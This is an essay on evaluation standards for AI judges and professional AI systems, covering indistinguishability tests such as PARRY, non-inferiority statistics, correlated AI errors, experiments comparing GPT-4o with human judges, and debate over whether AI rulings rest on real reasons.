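*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) describes a machine that is right but easy to distinguish from a human. The top minor league in American baseball has used radar to decide whether a pitch was a strike. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics of the robot umpire admit that it is more accurate. But a robot that followed the rulebook literally would call a strike when the ball only clipped the edge of the strike zone, whereas human umpires usually call such pitches balls.

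Hasday also gives an example of why being no worse than humans may not be enough. The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the decisions of US immigration judges. In 2005, a federal appeals court complained that it had reversed the board, wholly or partly, in 40% of cases over the past year. An AI as good as the board's members would pass a non-inferiority test, but by the appeals court's standard it would still get many contested cases wrong.

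### PARRY and the paranoid patients

An early test of indistinguishability used PARRY, a program that the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built to simulate a patient with paranoia. PARRY searched each sentence an interviewer typed for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called "anger", a threat raised one called "fear", and both increased "mistrust". PARRY then picked a reply from prewritten lists according to these variables.

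Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without telling them that one was a program. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of a computing society, who might have been better at spotting a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%).

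These results are close to chance, but they don't show that psychiatrists could never do better. The 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66%, so their true rate could have been nearly two in three. The interviewers also had no reason to ask questions that might expose a program. Colby and Hilf concede that PARRY would have failed a test in which experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

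PARRY also had the advantage of imitating people whose answers are often strange. In one transcript, the psychiatrist asked why people stared at the patient, and PARRY replied, "What about my looks?" An evasive answer from a paranoid patient looks like a symptom. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that three clinicians who interviewed early versions of the program diagnosed brain damage. The program processed English poorly and gave irrelevant replies, which the clinicians mistook for symptoms.

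Indistinguishability was a sensible standard for PARRY because Colby wanted to model how paranoid people think. A version that answered every question calmly would have been a worse simulation. But someone who builds a program to prescribe antibiotics doesn't want it to reproduce doctors' mistakes.

Colby and colleagues also describe a more useful imitation test, proposed by the psychologist Robert Abelson. Suppose people can tell a man's typed answers from a woman's 70% of the time. A program then secretly takes the man's place. If people still pick out the woman about 70% of the time, the program is an acceptable imitation of a man in that respect. A rate of 90% would suggest that the program was "too male", and 55% that it was "not male enough".

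Researchers could use the same design to compare professors with students. If specialists can tell a professor's prescriptions from a student's 70% of the time, and the rate rises to 90% when an AI replaces the professor, the AI's prescriptions differ more from the student's than the professor's do. That could mean the AI prescribes better than the professor. If researchers instead asked the specialists which prescriptions came from a machine, the same difference would count as a failure.

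### Recognisable because it is better

An AI judge could stand out by making better decisions than people, as full-strength Stockfish did in chess. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. In one of his experiments, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

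Anyone reading those rulings could have picked out the AI's by looking for the ones without errors. A developer would have had to add mistakes to make the AI's rulings indistinguishable from the judges'. The main problem with using indistinguishability to measure quality is that it requires the AI to copy human errors.

Resemblance to experts is still useful when there is no independent standard. If an AI recommends a treatment that no specialist would choose, it may have found something better or made a serious mistake, and evaluators may be unable to tell which. Staying within the range of what experts do limits that risk. This only requires each decision to be one that some competent expert might have made. The AI doesn't need to write like a human or make errors at the human rate.

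### The average practitioner

Volokh's Modified John Henry Test instead requires a program to perform as well as the average practitioner it would replace. Volokh compares such a program to self-driving cars, which would be useful if they drove as well as ordinary drivers, even though ordinary drivers have plenty of accidents. If a program is as good as the people it replaces and also cheaper and faster, he sees little reason to insist on using people.

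Volokh also thinks this is how employers already treat human workers. A law firm partner checks each brief a junior lawyer writes. If the briefs are good enough for long enough, the firm makes the junior lawyer a partner and stops checking every one. The firm doesn't ask for perfection or try to find out how the new partner thinks, and he would treat a program the same way.

This is a strong argument against demanding that an AI be perfect. A hospital that rejects a program with a 5% error rate and keeps doctors with an 8% error rate is choosing more mistakes. Many people also can't afford a lawyer, so their realistic alternative to an AI's advice may be no advice.

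But the average practitioner can be a low bar, and sometimes the reason is easy to fix. The Board of Immigration Appeals receives nearly 30,000 appeals a year and has had at most 23 members, so each member must decide at least 1,304 appeals a year, or about five every working day. An AI that matched their accuracy would be a good replacement for overworked judges, but hiring more judges might improve the decisions. A court can use Volokh's threshold to judge whether replacing judges with an AI would make decisions worse, but not whether either is good enough.

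An average also shows little about who gains and who loses. If all clients switched from their lawyers to an AI of average quality, clients of the worst lawyers would get better advice and clients of the best would get worse advice. Volokh partly allows for this, since he would compare the AI with the class of practitioners a particular client would otherwise hire.

### Showing that an AI is no worse

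Volokh also suggests comparing briefs written by an AI alone with briefs that a human lawyer has edited. If a blind panel finds "no measurable difference", he thinks, paying the editor may no longer be worthwhile. But a small test can fail to detect a large difference. If about 80% of briefs normally pass, the AI's pass rate in a test of ten briefs has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points. Someone who wanted to get rid of the editors could make that result more likely by running a smaller test.

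A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is worse than the humans by at least the margin, then looking for evidence against that assumption. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in performance (AI minus human) and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval is above the negative of the margin.

Suppose evaluators find the AI's decisions acceptable in 78 of 100 cases and human decisions acceptable in 80 of another 100, and the margin is 10 points. The difference is −2 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

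standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 points

The 95% interval is −2 ± 1.96 × 5.8, or about −13 to +9 points, so the AI may be anywhere from 13 points worse than the humans to 9 points better. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. It also includes −10, so the researchers have not shown non-inferiority.

The table shows what happens if the approval rates stay at 78% and 80% but the study gets larger.

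| Cases on each side | 95% interval for the difference | Significantly different? | Non-inferior with a 10-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13.3 to +9.3 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | −7.6 to +3.6 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | −3.1 to −0.9 | Yes, the AI is worse | Yes |

In the last row, the AI is both significantly worse and non-inferior. Both can be true because the study has shown that the AI is worse, but by much less than 10 points.

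Having the AI and the humans decide the same cases can make a small study more informative. If the evaluators' verdicts on the two differed in only ten of 100 cases, with six favouring the humans and four the AI, the interval would be about −8 to +4 percentage points, which would be enough to show non-inferiority. But this calculation assumes one verdict per decision, and it would need adjusting for several evaluators who often disagree.

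The result also depends on the margin, and statistics can't determine what it should be. With a 10-point margin, a system could pass despite making nearly ten extra unacceptable decisions in every 100, which might be tolerable for draft emails but probably not for meningitis treatment. The comparator also matters. If developers compare each new system only with the one before it, approval could fall from 80% to 71%, then to 62%, without any system being 10 points worse than the last. Keeping human experts in every comparison would prevent this.

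### Rare errors and repeated errors

Equal approval rates can hide very different mistakes. Suppose doctors make 200 minor mistakes in 1,000 decisions, while an AI makes 190 minor mistakes and 10 fatal ones. Evaluators would approve of 80% of the decisions from each. But if a fatal mistake is 100 times as bad as a minor one, the AI does nearly six times as much harm.

A typical study could miss rare fatal mistakes. If an AI makes a fatal mistake in one of every 100 decisions, a study of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 90%. Even 300 cases without a fatal mistake would leave open a true rate of about 1%. Researchers therefore need a separate limit for grave errors and should include cases chosen to provoke them. They should also count the humans' grave errors, since doctors and lawyers make them too.

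An AI can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice about whether to break a contract. In each case, a more profitable opportunity had come up and the client could fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The advice clients got from human lawyers would depend on which lawyer they asked, but if they all used the same AI system, nearly all of them would get the same advice, even if it was wrong.

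Suppose 1,000 court cases a year depend on the same legal question, and any judge has a 20% chance of misunderstanding it. With many human judges, roughly 200 cases will be decided wrongly. With a single AI that has the same 20% chance of misunderstanding the question, either none will be or all 1,000 will. The expected number is 200 either way, so comparing averages would show no difference between the AI and the judges.

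It isn't obvious whether one AI mistake repeated in 200 rulings is worse than 200 separate human errors. Once someone finds the AI's mistake, a single correction can fix it everywhere, whereas correcting the human errors may take 200 appeals. But disagreement among human judges draws attention to a difficult question, and an AI that makes the same mistake in every ruling produces no such disagreement.

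Hasday considers a similar objection to robot umpires, that one programming mistake would do more damage than one umpire's bad call. He thinks the objection applies at most to borderline cases. Baseball has tested a system in which a human umpire makes each call and teams can appeal to the robot, keeping their right to appeal only if the appeal succeeds. Courts could similarly make the losing side pay a penalty if it appealed to an AI judge and lost again. People would then mostly appeal against clear errors, leaving the borderline cases to human judges.

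### Precedent or sympathy

The choice of standard matters even more when experts and an AI disagree about what should affect a decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, then compared GPT-4o's decisions across versions to see which of the two factors affected them.

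Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had already run the experiment with 31 US federal judges. The judges' rates of upholding the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. Precedent did strongly affect GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant didn't, and prompting failed to make it act more like the judges.

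GPT-4o therefore failed to match the experts, but Posner and Saran ask whether that made it a better or worse judge. They point out that it behaved much like law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), 91 students at elite law schools took part in the same experiment and also responded to precedent but not to sympathy. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but students' lack of experience is reason enough, so this doesn't show that they are wrong to ignore sympathy.

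GPT-4o seems to have handled sympathy better than the judges did. Spamann and Klöhn chose legally irrelevant differences between the defendants, and two people with the same legal case should get the same ruling on appeal. Experienced judges may use sympathy to notice when a strict reading of the law would be unjust, but then they could have said so in their written reasons, which never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

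It is less clear whether GPT-4o was right to follow precedent. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak, so a careful judge might reasonably have declined to follow it. GPT-4o may have applied the law more faithfully than the judges did, or it may have given one earlier ruling too much weight.

The evidence about human judges is also mixed. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In Spamann (2021), *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal, and the study found no effect of precedent. So the finding that precedent has little influence on judges in these experiments is better supported than the finding that sympathy has a lot.

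A source-blind panel would probably have missed the effect of sympathy. If its members had read the judges' opinions one at a time, they would have seen arguments about precedent and policy and nothing about the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn detected the effect only because they assigned the defendants at random and compared the results. Volokh proposes a similar check for AI judges, in which the program gets the same case twice with only a witness's race or sex changed. Unlike a human judge, who would remember the first version, a program can start afresh each time.

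### Three ways to show that an AI judge is more accurate

Hasday doesn't want courts to settle for an AI that is merely good enough. He proposes three ways, based on consensus, comparison and process, to show that an AI judge is more accurate than human judges.

Consensus means everyone with a stake in the decisions accepts that the machine is more accurate. Robot umpires have reached this point, and baseball uses the same kind of technology to grade its human umpires. No AI judge has reached it, and it is hard to see how one could in areas of law where people disagree about what makes a decision right.

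A comparison requires an agreed aim, a way to measure success, and evidence that the AI does better on that measure. Bail hearings are one of the few areas where people have tried this. Supporters of algorithms say the aim is to make sure defendants return to court and don't commit crimes, while jailing as few people as possible. They measure success by missed hearings and new arrests. Hasday cites an estimate that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people than judges do.

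Critics dispute every part of this argument. Some say that reducing racial disparities is an equally important aim. Others object that people miss hearings because they are ill or have no childcare, and that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol. There is also evidence that at least one widely used algorithm predicts no better than people with little knowledge of criminal justice. The value of an independent standard depends on the reasons for choosing it.

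Hasday proposes measuring how often higher courts agree with the AI. For example, the Board of Immigration Appeals could assign cases at random to human members and AI judges, then compare how often federal appeals courts reversed each group. Because the losing side chooses whether to appeal, he also suggests a new court that would review a random sample of decisions. Single members usually decide the board's cases without a written opinion, so writing style would reveal little about which decisions came from the AI.

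Reversal by a higher court would be a practical test of an AI's decisions, but a reversal is only another legal opinion. Hasday argues that court systems already treat higher courts as more accurate than lower ones. But if the higher court's judges were influenced by how sympathetic a defendant was, an AI that was influenced in the same way would score better than one that wasn't.

Hasday's third approach relies on how the AI reaches its decision. The AI would predict how every qualified judge would rule on a case and then give the majority's ruling. He bases this on the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single judge. With three judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

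*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 23 about 84%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 23 is right only about 16% of the time, so majority voting makes a widespread misunderstanding worse. The gain also shrinks if judges tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have similar training and read the same arguments.

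The AI would also have to turn uncertain predictions into votes. Hasday imagines that two judges each have a two-thirds chance of granting a request and another judge is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's most likely vote gives a 2–1 majority for granting it. But if the court assigned one of the three at random, the chance of a denial would be five in nine. Even if the AI solved this problem perfectly, it would still copy any error that most judges share.

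### Good reasons and real reasons

All three standards assess what an AI decides or writes. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that this can never be enough for a court, because even an AI ruling that matched a good judge's word for word would lack something people are entitled to expect from a legal decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict exactly what any judge would write. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words. That explains how the ruling came about, but it doesn't justify making Tom pay. The ruling may contain excellent legal arguments, but the monster didn't reach its decision because of them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the same is true of any AI that works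 by finding correlations in data.

Volokh had answered a version of this objection five years earlier. He says an AI judge should give reasons that support its decision, and deliberately avoids saying it should explain how it reached the decision. In his view, human judges do much the same, because they often can't tell why they believed one witness over another. They react first and then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. If the explanation is convincing, he doesn't think it matters what happened inside the judge or the machine.

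The war crimes experiment gives Volokh some support. The defendant's character appears to have affected the judges' rulings, but their written reasons didn't mention it. If a decision is valid only when the stated reasons are the real ones, some human decisions would be invalid too.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that people can only suspect this of a human judge, but know it of an AI. He also argues that the process itself matters, because in many cases there is no right answer until a court has decided. People can accept a ruling they disagree with if the court reached it by weighing reasons, but he thinks they have no such reason to accept a ruling based on correlations. Posner seems to have a similar intuition about very close cases, where he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

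The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a decision based on correlations can't also be based on reasons. A scientist could in principle describe everything in a judge's brain as chemistry, and most people would still say the judge had reasons. GPT-4o's rulings changed when the precedent changed, so they depended on at least one thing that lawyers count as a reason. That doesn't prove GPT-4o understood why precedent matters, and Posner warns that an AI's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. But a better account of how these systems work might show that some of them do more than the syntax monster.

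If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, source-blind ratings can't justify replacing judges, however good the AI's scores are. But his argument doesn't apply to every profession. He accepts that the syntax monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because people want a forecast to be accurate and don't expect it to justify anything. The same seems true of a diagnosis. He would extend the objection to decisions such as whether to give someone a loan, where the person affected may be owed a justification as well as an accurate prediction.
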